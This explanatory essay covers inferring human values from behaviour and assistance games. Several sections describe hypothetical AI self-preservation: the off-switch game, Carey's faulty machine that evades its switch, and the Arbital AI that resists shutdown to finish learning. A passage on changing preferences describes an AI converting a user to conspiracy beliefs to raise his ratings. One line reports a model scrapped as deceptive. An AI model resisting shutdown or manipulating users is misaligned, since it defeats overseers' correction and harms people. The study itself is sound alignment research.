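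Most of this shows that the true pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the behaviour. The shortest program for predicting a person might compute what they want and then how they would pursue it, including their biases. In that case the true pair would be among the simplest, and the degenerate pairs, which have to contain the policy, would have no advantage. The points about culture and changes of mind count against this possibility but don't exclude it. Even then, simplicity would not rule out the sign-flipped pair, because it is always about as short as the true pair. It is also the most dangerous of the four, since a machine that adopted it would work against the person.

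### Christiano's "easy" problem

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar position in 2015 in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, though he did not prove a theorem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is to use these to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". This is the easy version because real systems have limited data and computing power. Christiano considers it wide open, and very tough even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

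A machine can match a person, mistakes included, using only a table of what the person does in each situation. To do better than the person, it also needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to discard. That model therefore also determines what counts as the person's goal, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair" and not an afterthought.

Ordinary machine learning can't supply such a model, because it improves a model by comparing its predictions with data. All the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call compatible make the same predictions, so this comparison can't distinguish between them.

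Christiano notes that existing error models mostly add random noise to rational choice, whereas real decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He thinks any principled answer to what the brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which people do not want machines to pursue for them. He doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing human behaviour completely. Advances in cognitive science might provide an answer, but he thinks they are more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

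He still considers the approach promising for AI safety. In narrow domains such as driving somewhere, people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right, which may be why inverse reinforcement learning has worked well for recommending routes. He doubts that the same would be true of designing a city or running a company.

### Does the answer lie inside the head?

One reply accepts that behaviour is ambiguous but applies the preference for simplicity to the person as a physical system. The commenter Veedrac objected that Armstrong and Mindermann had compared mathematical functions, and had not ruled out that simplicity could distinguish a physical person competently pursuing a good outcome from one "optimizing nega-competently for a bad outcome". On this view, people have emotional states that are good or bad for them, and anyone who understood those states would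 know whether to assign a person a given reward function or its negative. This reply comes closer than any other to answering the argument about simplicity, because it uses evidence that isn't contained in a policy. It doesn't affect the first theorem, which concerns only behaviour.

An example in Armstrong and Mindermann's own appendix supports it. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which he can beat only with one particular pair of cards. He is unlikely to hold that pair, but he has been playing very confidently. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and calling makes sense under both. But if Alice were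 a computer program, we could check whether it estimates its chances from the cards and calls when it is likely to win, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when it is likely to lose.

Reading an agent's values from its program works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables. Even complete knowledge of the mechanism may not be enough. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to press a different button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent might want to press the first button, with the switch acting like coercive brain surgery. It might instead want to press the second, with the switch releasing it from a constraint, or the switch might change what it enjoys. A commenter answered that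 the puzzle is insoluble only because it leaves out the biology, and that the switch's effect on the agent's evolutionary fitness would show whether it damages the agent. That would settle the matter only if the agent's goals were the same as evolution's, and Armstrong and Mindermann are certain that human goals are not.

The choice between these readings matters in practice once a machine can press the switch. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can turn someone into a perfect maximiser of any reward it selects. If the machine assigns even a small probability to the view that the altered person's wants are what count, it may gain by selecting a reward that is very easy to satisfy and does little harm by the person's original standards.

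Armstrong answers Veedrac directly in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that having a preference is an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the world. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People naturally interpret one another in a particular way because they have evolved machinery for empathy. To someone with that machinery, "Thor is angry" can seem a simpler account of a thunderstorm than electromagnetism, although the Thor account is far more complex for a machine without it. Such a machine could predict people perfectly and still interpret them as fully rational, and Armstrong thinks that interpretation would not be wrong.

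Veedrac replied with an analogy to temperature. We can use a scale where hotter things get larger numbers or one where they get smaller numbers, and simplicity gives no reason to prefer either, but some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, the sign of a reward function may be a matter of convention, while the liking it represents is not. This seems right as a criticism of the claim that preferences aren't facts, but a machine still can't identify those preferences unless someone specifies which brain states amount to liking something. The reply therefore replaces assumptions about how rational people are with an assumption about what their brain states mean.

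### People already judge one another's mistakes

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree about who made a mistake, which is puzzling if behaviour reveals nothing about values. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this puzzle themselves. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People's agreement is therefore consistent with the theorem, and shows only that the missing assumptions exist.

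Rohin Shah, who discusses ways around the result in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, finds it perplexing that people so easily tell rational behaviour from its exact opposite. One commenter doubted that they do. If one business owner maximised profit and another tried to maximise losses but failed, the commenter would not expect to tell them apart, and would doubt that they really differed. Shah answered that he would disbelieve the description of the second owner, because he has a strong prior that people pursue what they want. Another commenter suggested that people understand each other by simulating other minds on similar brains, and pointed out that they are worse at understanding people whose brains work unusually. If so, a machine with a very different design wouldn't automatically make the same assumptions.

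### How many assumptions are enough?

The most practical reply is that the theorem is correct but matters little if a few obvious assumptions exclude the absurd planner-reward pairs. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one commenter said he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. Anyone who accepts that he preferred the sandwich can reject the indifferent and sign-flipped explanations. Another proposed requiring the planner to be good at achieving the reward, or at least much better than chance.

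Armstrong replied that ruling out particular wrong rewards is easy, but a vast number of others remain, many simpler than the true one. Someone who kept adding examples until only the true reward was left would in effect have written it out by hand. The first commenter was not persuaded, arguing that one test removes large groups of rewards at a time and that a learned reward might generalise from a reasonable amount of data. Requiring that people do better than chance at getting what they want has a different weakness. If people's actions were, for reasons nobody yet understands, making the future worse than random actions would, a machine that relied on this assumption would infer that they want that future.

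Nobody has proved how many assumptions are needed to infer values from behaviour. In *other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong guesses that a few will probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. He also warns that programmers who "correct a bug" in a value-learning system are often inserting their own preferences. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still holds that methods which use behaviour alone depend on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. Some researchers try to learn that link from tasks where they already know the reward, but knowing the reward is itself an assumption.

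Such an assumption is safer in some cases than in others. Rawat and Rust give the example of a professional tennis player who is serving and almost certainly wants to win. Researchers could set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, then infer from the serves how likely the player thought each strategy was to succeed. In most of life, nobody can specify the reward this way.

With weaker assumptions about the person, an observer can infer less from their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the person is learning, and that their average regret shrinks towards zero. An observer can then identify the person's preferred action in each state, but in general not how they rank the others. Assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational gives guarantees on the whole reward, but requires that the person know the exact value of every action.

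Shah suggests another assumption: that what people say and what they do should mostly point to the same preferences, with rules for the cases where they conflict. The dieter who takes the muffin every day may say, if asked, that she wishes she had taken the soup. The theorem still applies to her answer, because speaking is also behaviour, and her words could be explained by a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants. Using her answer as evidence of her preferences therefore requires a normative assumption, though one most people would grant.

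## The view that the machine should stay uncertain and keep learning from people

In most of the methods described so far, an observer infers a reward or a set of rewards from someone's behaviour and then gives the result to a machine to maximise, so any mistake in the result becomes part of the machine's goal. Stuart Russell and his colleagues propose that the machine should instead aim to satisfy a reward that only the person knows. The machine starts out unsure what that reward is and treats whatever the person does as evidence about it. It never treats this evidence as a final specification, so it can always learn from a correction.

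Russell's recent comments are consistent with this view. When OpenAI scrapped a planned model in autumn 2026 because tests had shown it to be deceptive, he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* that it was about time. A Ukrainian report of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), adds that he regrets introducing the term "alignment" for this problem in 2014. He thinks the term has led people to aim for a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

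### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the proposal mathematically. It starts from a flaw in the idea that a robot should copy a person's reward. A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but it should want them to get coffee rather than want coffee itself.

Their model, now usually called an assistance game, is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot. Both players' actions affect the next state. The reward R(s, a, b; θ) depends on the state s, the human's action a, the robot's action b and a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. Both players start out knowing the probability of each value of θ, but only the human sees the actual value. At every step, both players see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward.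 This shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot a reason to learn, without anyone programming these behaviours explicitly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current probabilities for θ. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which the human behaves as if the robot were not there. The robot's best response is then to infer the reward from the human's behaviour and maximise the average reward over the remaining possible values of θ.

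### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

That special case is usually not the best the two players can do. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items, either two of one kind or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

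Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, and would do the same for any θ below 0.5, so the robot's average estimate of θ is 0.25. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each instead, they would have lost 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot would have concluded that they valued both equally and made 50 of each, worth 50.

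Making two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each gives 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas the expert does so only at exactly 0.5. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to 69.3, because most values of θ involve a clear preference. But the gain shows that even if the robot expects an expert demonstration, giving one may not be the best way to teach it.

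Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found larger differences in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. A simulated expert went straight to the best spot on a grid and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. A simulated teacher also visited other good areas, and the robot's regret was lower. They conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in ways that teach quickly, even if those users get less reward. If so, the standard behavioural models can be wrong about perfectly rational people just because those people know that a machine is learning from them.

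### The off switch

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal would change this.

Suppose a robot in the two-room house is considering knocking down the wall between the rooms. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the person will like the result, which would be worth 10, and a 20% chance that they will hate it, which would be worth −20. The robot has three options:

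- Go ahead without asking, which is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Announce the plan and wait. A rational person who would hate the result switches the robot off, so this is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Waiting beats the next best option by 4. For any beliefs about the value U of the plan, if the person is rational, this advantage is

Δ = the smaller of (average of max(U, 0)) and (average of max(−U, 0))

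The robot's gain from letting the person decide is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly. The person's decision is useful information, and ignoring free information can't help.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. It also shrinks if the person makes mistakes, as in the last column here, where they make the wrong decision 10% of the time:

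| Chance that the person hates the result | Go ahead | Wait (person always right) | Wait (person wrong 10% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 5.3% | 8.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With a fallible person, the robot stops waiting once it is about 95% sure that they will like the result. Sometimes this is what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But by the same calculation, a robot would also stop waiting if it were wrongly confident that an adult would like the result.

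For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (chance of a correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets a plan of value U go ahead, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of corrections that depend on how good the plan is. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections happened at random, regardless of the plan's value.

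In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to defer to people but made it less useful, especially when it had many plans to choose from.

### A mistake in the machine's beliefs

These results assume that the machine draws the right conclusions from what it sees. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. In its game, a machine chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person knows θ and recommends a path. One machine in ten has a sign error and calculates the value of the risky path as 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for either θ, so the faulty machine takes the risky path whatever the person recommends. If θ is 1, the result is −50. There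 is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which takes 2.5 off the average. No other case earns more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying it would lose reward. The machine is uncertain about θ but treats its formula as certain. Programmers can do better by hard-coding the machine to shut down on command. The person then recommends the safe path and shuts down any machine that ignores the advice, for an average of 0.9. But if the machine can reach the risky outcome by a route where the switch doesn't work, it will. Carey also considers compensating the machine for the reward it loses by shutting down. This fails if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

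Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify, so that shutdown works even when the rest of the system is wrong. An advocate of assistance games could reply that bugs threaten almost any design, and that the machine's prior should be broad enough to include the true reward. In principle, the prior could give some probability to every program that computes a reward. But no computer could reason exactly with such a prior, and approximations may again exclude the true reward. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the prior would also have to include assumptions about how rational people are.

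### When the machine has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, find out reliably by other means whether the person would like the wall gone, and then decide. In the first row of the table, this would be worth 8, the same as waiting for a person who is always right and more than waiting for one who is sometimes wrong.

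Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this a general objection. An AI believes that one of three utility functions is the true one and starts to pursue the first. When its programmers walk towards the off switch, it concludes that the true one must be the second or the third. Suppose, for illustration, that a compromise between those two would achieve 50, people acting without the AI would achieve 60, and the AI could achieve 100 if it knew which function was right. Shutting down beats the compromise, but the AI does better still if it evades shutdown, studies people until it knows which function is right, and then achieves nearly 100. An AI that expects to learn the true utility function later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now.

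Programmers could try to prevent this by making the AI believe that human behaviour can't reveal the right function. But the AI accepted shutdown only because it expected people to pursue that function, and if they do, it can learn from watching them. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't help either, because the AI would average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the average as if it were a fixed goal.

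One reply is that an AI which has correctly learned what people want, and can provide it better than they can, would be right to keep running, so the objection matters only if the AI learns the wrong values. Arbital's argument includes the same point. If we could write a prior that was sure to lead to our true values, we could let the AI act on it, but we want an off switch because nobody knows how to write such a prior. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what the colour is, so it has a reason to ask people about colours but not about whether they want paperclips.

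Uncertainty delays serious damage from a wrong model of people, but it doesn't fix the model. The delay could still be valuable, because a machine with much left to learn has a reason to accept correction, and researchers could use the time to improve the model.

### Solving the games

Another objection is that realistic assistance games are too hard to solve. The 2016 method treats the two players as a single planner who decides, at each step, what the human should do for every possible reward θ. With 5 human actions and 20 possible rewards, a single step has 5²⁰ such plans, or about 95 trillion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. Its method still finds an optimal solution, and it no longer requires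 the human to be rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version in which both players learn over many rounds, but their performance is guaranteed only relative to a fixed fraction of the reward that the best joint policy would have earned.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the person can see the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

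An assistant trained with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the plan gets most blocks wrong at first, so early in training it mainly learns that building loses points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could encourage it to stop the person from building.

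The AssistanceZero algorithm separates guessing the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, then uses those predictions to try out possible moves before choosing one.

The assistant trains with a simulated person, so it needs a model of human behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of five people. The two models that only maximised reward, one of which was roughly Boltzmann-rational, were the worst at predicting what people did. They also built much too fast, completing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while the human subjects completed 25%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning. It predicted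 actions well and built at about the human pace.

They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, first with simulated people and then with real ones:

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions by the simulated person | Helpfulness rating from real people (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 3% | 241 | 1.7 |
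| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed others that were wrong in the same way.

This largely answers the objection about computation for games of this kind. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the assistant was unsure only about which house to build. Laidlaw and colleagues supplied the correct rule for scoring any house and a large set of example houses. Nobody can yet supply the equivalent for human values.

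They suggest training language models in a similar way, with chat messages as the moves and written task descriptions as the hidden goals. One model would play the user, and another, which could see the task description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user unless it also fooled the judge, and it would have a reason to ask clarifying questions.

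### Learning from someone who is still learning

In an assistance game, the person knows θ from the start, but people often have to discover what they like. Someone new to films may try several genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies an observer who sees such a person's choices but not how much they enjoyed each one.

An observer who knows only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero can learn only which option the person likes best, but this is easy to learn. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always guesses the person's most recent choice has total regret at most 1 higher than the person's.

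A Boltzmann-rational learner reveals more about their rewards. Their choices depend on their current estimates of those rewards, which improve over time. The observer estimates the difference in reward between two options by counting how often the learner chooses each and multiplying the logarithm of the ratio by λ. Suppose λ = 1 and an experienced viewer chooses thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%. A thriller is then worth log(0.7/0.2), or 1.25, more than a comedy. If the viewer chose at random for the first 100 evenings, the expected counts give an estimate of 0.66 after 200 evenings and 1.13 after 1,000.

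The paper proves that this works in general, including when choices affect later states. If the learner's total error over T steps grows no faster than √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error shrinks towards zero. But the bound becomes very weak if the learner almost never chooses one of the options, and the options people avoid are often the ones a machine most needs to learn about.

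### Ambiguity as a reason to ask

In an assistance game, the machine doesn't need to find a unique reward. It has a reason to ask only when the rewards that remain possible lead to different best actions. In the earlier example, the expert always took the muffin. Once the muffins run out, one reward that fits her behaviour gives 0.99 to the cake and −1 to the soup, and another swaps the two. If both rewards are equally likely, serving either dish is worth −0.005 on average, whereas asking her first is worth 0.99. By contrast, uncertainty about potential shaping gives the machine no reason to ask while the dynamics stay the same, because the shaped rewards all lead to the same best policy.

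However, the answer to a question is also behaviour, and the machine has to interpret it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that how an action changes the machine's beliefs depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. In the office supplies example, when the person makes one paperclip and one staple, θ is exactly 0.5 if they are ignoring the machine, but could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.55 if they are teaching it.

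The off switch raises the same difficulty. Under the normal distribution used above, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot should never defer if, on average, people become more likely to press the switch as the plan gets better. Someone who always acts against their own interests would behave this way, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, only an assumption about rationality can rule out such a person.

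The game also assumes that people have a reward function for the machine to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a machine can be uncertain about which utility function a person has while still assuming that the person has one.

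## The view that a reward function is the wrong description of human values

Some economists, philosophers and computer scientists doubt that people have a reward function at all. If they are right, more data and better models of human error won't solve the inverse problem, because it has no correct answer.

### Choice, welfare and commitment

Economists often say that someone who picks x over y has "revealed" a preference for x, and then define the person's utility as a number that is higher for whatever they prefer. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, points out that under these definitions anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. This follows from the definitions alone, so it is no evidence of what is good for the person. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because a reward for copying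 the expert fits any deterministic behaviour.

Sen thinks a choice may be a compromise in which the chooser's own welfare is only one consideration. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) traces the argument to a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. In a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen illustrates the last two with torture. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, because their suffering lowers your own welfare. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment.

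Suppose the person in the two-room house would be more comfortable in A but stays in B because they promised to sit with a sick relative there. A reward of 1 for each step in B predicts their behaviour perfectly. A machine that treated this reward as a measure of welfare would conclude that they enjoy B, and might try to keep them there after the relative recovered.

A defender can answer that a reward function needn't measure welfare and could represent everything that motivates a person, including promises. Sen's later essay *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality* also disputes this, arguing that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even if those goals include the good of others. In *Rational Fools*, he proposes a richer structure in which people also rank whole preference rankings. The dieter who always takes the muffin might wish she preferred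 soup, which a single ranking of muffins and soup can't record.

### Options that a person can't rank

A reward function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, deny that human preferences are always this complete. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may have no preference between these without considering them equal. If they were exactly equal, an extra £100 for moving would be enough to make moving the better option, but for most people £100 wouldn't decide the choice.

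A softmax model can't represent this. If people in this position choose each option half the time, the model gives both options the same reward, and the £100 would then be enough to make a machine maximising that reward steer someone into emigrating.

The usual defence of complete preferences is that other people can exploit an agent who lacks them. Someone who can't rank staying against moving might give up staying for moving. If they also can't rank moving against staying with £100 less, they might then swap back and end up £100 poorer for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite 2023 work by Thornley and by Petersen showing that an agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down, which rules out the second swap here.

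Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A preference records only that one thing is better than another, and a machine without the reasons behind it will often predict wrongly in new situations. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person judges the options by each value separately, weighs those judgements against each other where possible, and acts on a ranking that may leave some options uncompared.

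Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a machine should follow the norms of its role instead of maximising anyone's preferences. A good assistant would help the would-be emigrant understand both options without pretending to know which is better. They think developers of language models already do something like this without describing it that way. Raters mostly judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their ratings are evidence about a standard, not about what they personally want.

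### A task that no reward expresses

Even someone with complete preferences may want something that the usual kind of reward function can't express. That kind is Markov, meaning that the reward for a step doesn't depend on anything that happened before it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks can't be expressed with a Markov reward. One example is making a robot on a grid always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

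A smaller case with the same structure is a parent who sets Ann's bedtime and then Ben's every evening. Early and late are both fine as long as the children get the same. The state is the child whose turn it is, and the action is "early" or "late". The parent's choices don't affect whose turn comes next, so the value of any policy is one number for Ann's bedtime, a(early) or a(late), plus one for Ben's, b(early) or b(late). The reward has to meet two requirements:

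- Early for both beats early for Ann and late for Ben: a(early) + b(early) > a(early) + b(late), so b(early) > b(late).
- Late for both beats late for Ann and early for Ben: a(late) + b(late) > a(late) + b(early), so b(late) > b(early).

Suppose a parent wants Ben to go to bed early when Ann does, and to stay up when she does. No reward that scores each child's bedtime separately can capture both preferences. If the parent always puts both children to bed early, an observer would not notice the problem, because a reward of 1 for each early bedtime fits that behaviour perfectly. The error appears when circumstances change, such as when a school play keeps Ann up late. The parent would then let Ben stay up too, but a machine with the learned reward would send him to bed.

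Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly all the settings they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, since learning algorithms rarely find the best one. They prove that if someone cares about several things, each with its own reward, a single reward can reproduce that person's ranking of policies only if the person ranks them by a weighted sum of the separate rewards. So no single reward can represent a parent who wants the worse-off child to do as well as possible.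 Suppose the parent has one treat to give away. Giving it to Ann leaves Ben with 0, giving it to Ben leaves Ann with 0, and flipping a coin gives each child 0.5 on average. The parent prefers to flip the coin. But under any single reward, the coin flip is worth the average of the other two options, so it can't be better than both.

Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Many people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this with a utility function in which each extra unit adds less. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards cannot be adjusted in this way if the discount factor is at least 0.5, because any two rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order give totals that differ only by shifting and scaling.

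They also consider instructions about what must remain possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". In the two-room house, moving from A to B obeys this instruction if the door opens from both sides, but breaks it if the door locks behind you. Someone who knows which door the house has can write a reward that ranks policies correctly there, but no single reward works in both versions of the house.

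### Adding the past to the state

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) replies that Abel and colleagues' limits apply to rewards that are Markov in the original state space. If the state also records the last bedtime, a reward of 1 for repeating it expresses what the parent wants. The state can also record a promise to a sick relative, or the fact that the parent tossed a coin for the treat. The reward for Ann getting the treat can then depend on how the parent decided.

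Letting the reward depend on history restores expressiveness but makes the reward harder to infer. In the two-room house, including the last ten steps in the state increases the number of states from 2 to about 2,000, and Cao and colleagues' theorem leaves one unknown number for each state. If the reward can depend on the whole history, almost nothing constrains it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The shopper may like apples more, or may assign a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other.

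Some objections remain however much history the state includes. The reward function still assigns each state a single number, so it can't leave two options unranked. Whether someone can return to the start depends on the environment's dynamics, which a record of past steps doesn't fully describe.

### Preferences that change

Adding the person's current preferences to the state doesn't settle which preferences a machine should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100. After one exposure he believes them and rates further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Converting him is the best plan whenever the task lasts more than two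 steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have the same incentive.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences solves the problem if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories forever, even though he would lose interest if it stopped. The numbers don't determine which of Bob's preferences should count, because the same numbers could describe a child who hates piano practice at first and comes to love it. In that case, many people would side with the later preferences.

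Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing or combining the ratings. Each one either rewards influence that the person may not want or is so cautious that it prevents the AI from acting in many situations. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people can help friends whose preferences change even without a theory of how to do so.

If Bob had changed his mind only because he learned new facts, a machine could aim for what he would want if he were fully informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but note that it doesn't help when someone's values themselves change, or when their preferences have adapted to oppression or addiction. An observer who pools behaviour from before and after such a change may infer a reward the person never had.

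### People who want different things

Pooling the behaviour of several people raises the same problem. The standard argument for pooling is a theorem Harsanyi proved in 1955. If each person and the machine have utility functions, and the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the machine's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Skalse and Abate's result about weighted sums is the counterpart for reinforcement learning. Both theorems leave the weights unspecified and exclude the rule of doing the best for whoever is worst off.

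Developers usually combine ratings from many people and fit one reward to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that uses only the order in which each person ranks the options and ignores how much the options matter to them. If most raters don't notice that an image is demeaning, the fitted reward will favour it despite the objections of those it demeans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people a harm affects most, or letting copyright holders veto the copying of their stories even if most users would enjoy it. Choosing whose behaviour counts is a moral decision that someone has to make before inferring anything from behaviour.

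Another option is to learn separately what each person cares about. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They first learn a reward for each of several named values from comparisons of how much better one trajectory serves that value than another. They then use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find how much weight each agent gives each value.

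In a simulated fire, the values were professionalism and saving as many lives as possible, and the method recovered every agent's weights to within 0.002. It did worse with simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Recovered weights | Route comparisons predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
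| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |

The driver in the second row doesn't care about sustainability, but the method gave it 15% of the weight. The recovered weights still reproduced every driver's routes exactly, apart from ties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads also tend to use less fuel, so different mixtures of efficiency and sustainability lead to the same choices. Another possible reason for the error is that the drivers always took their best route, whereas the firefighters chose partly at random and so revealed more about their values. The wrong weights would matter if fast roads no longer tended to use less fuel, for example after a switch to electric cars.

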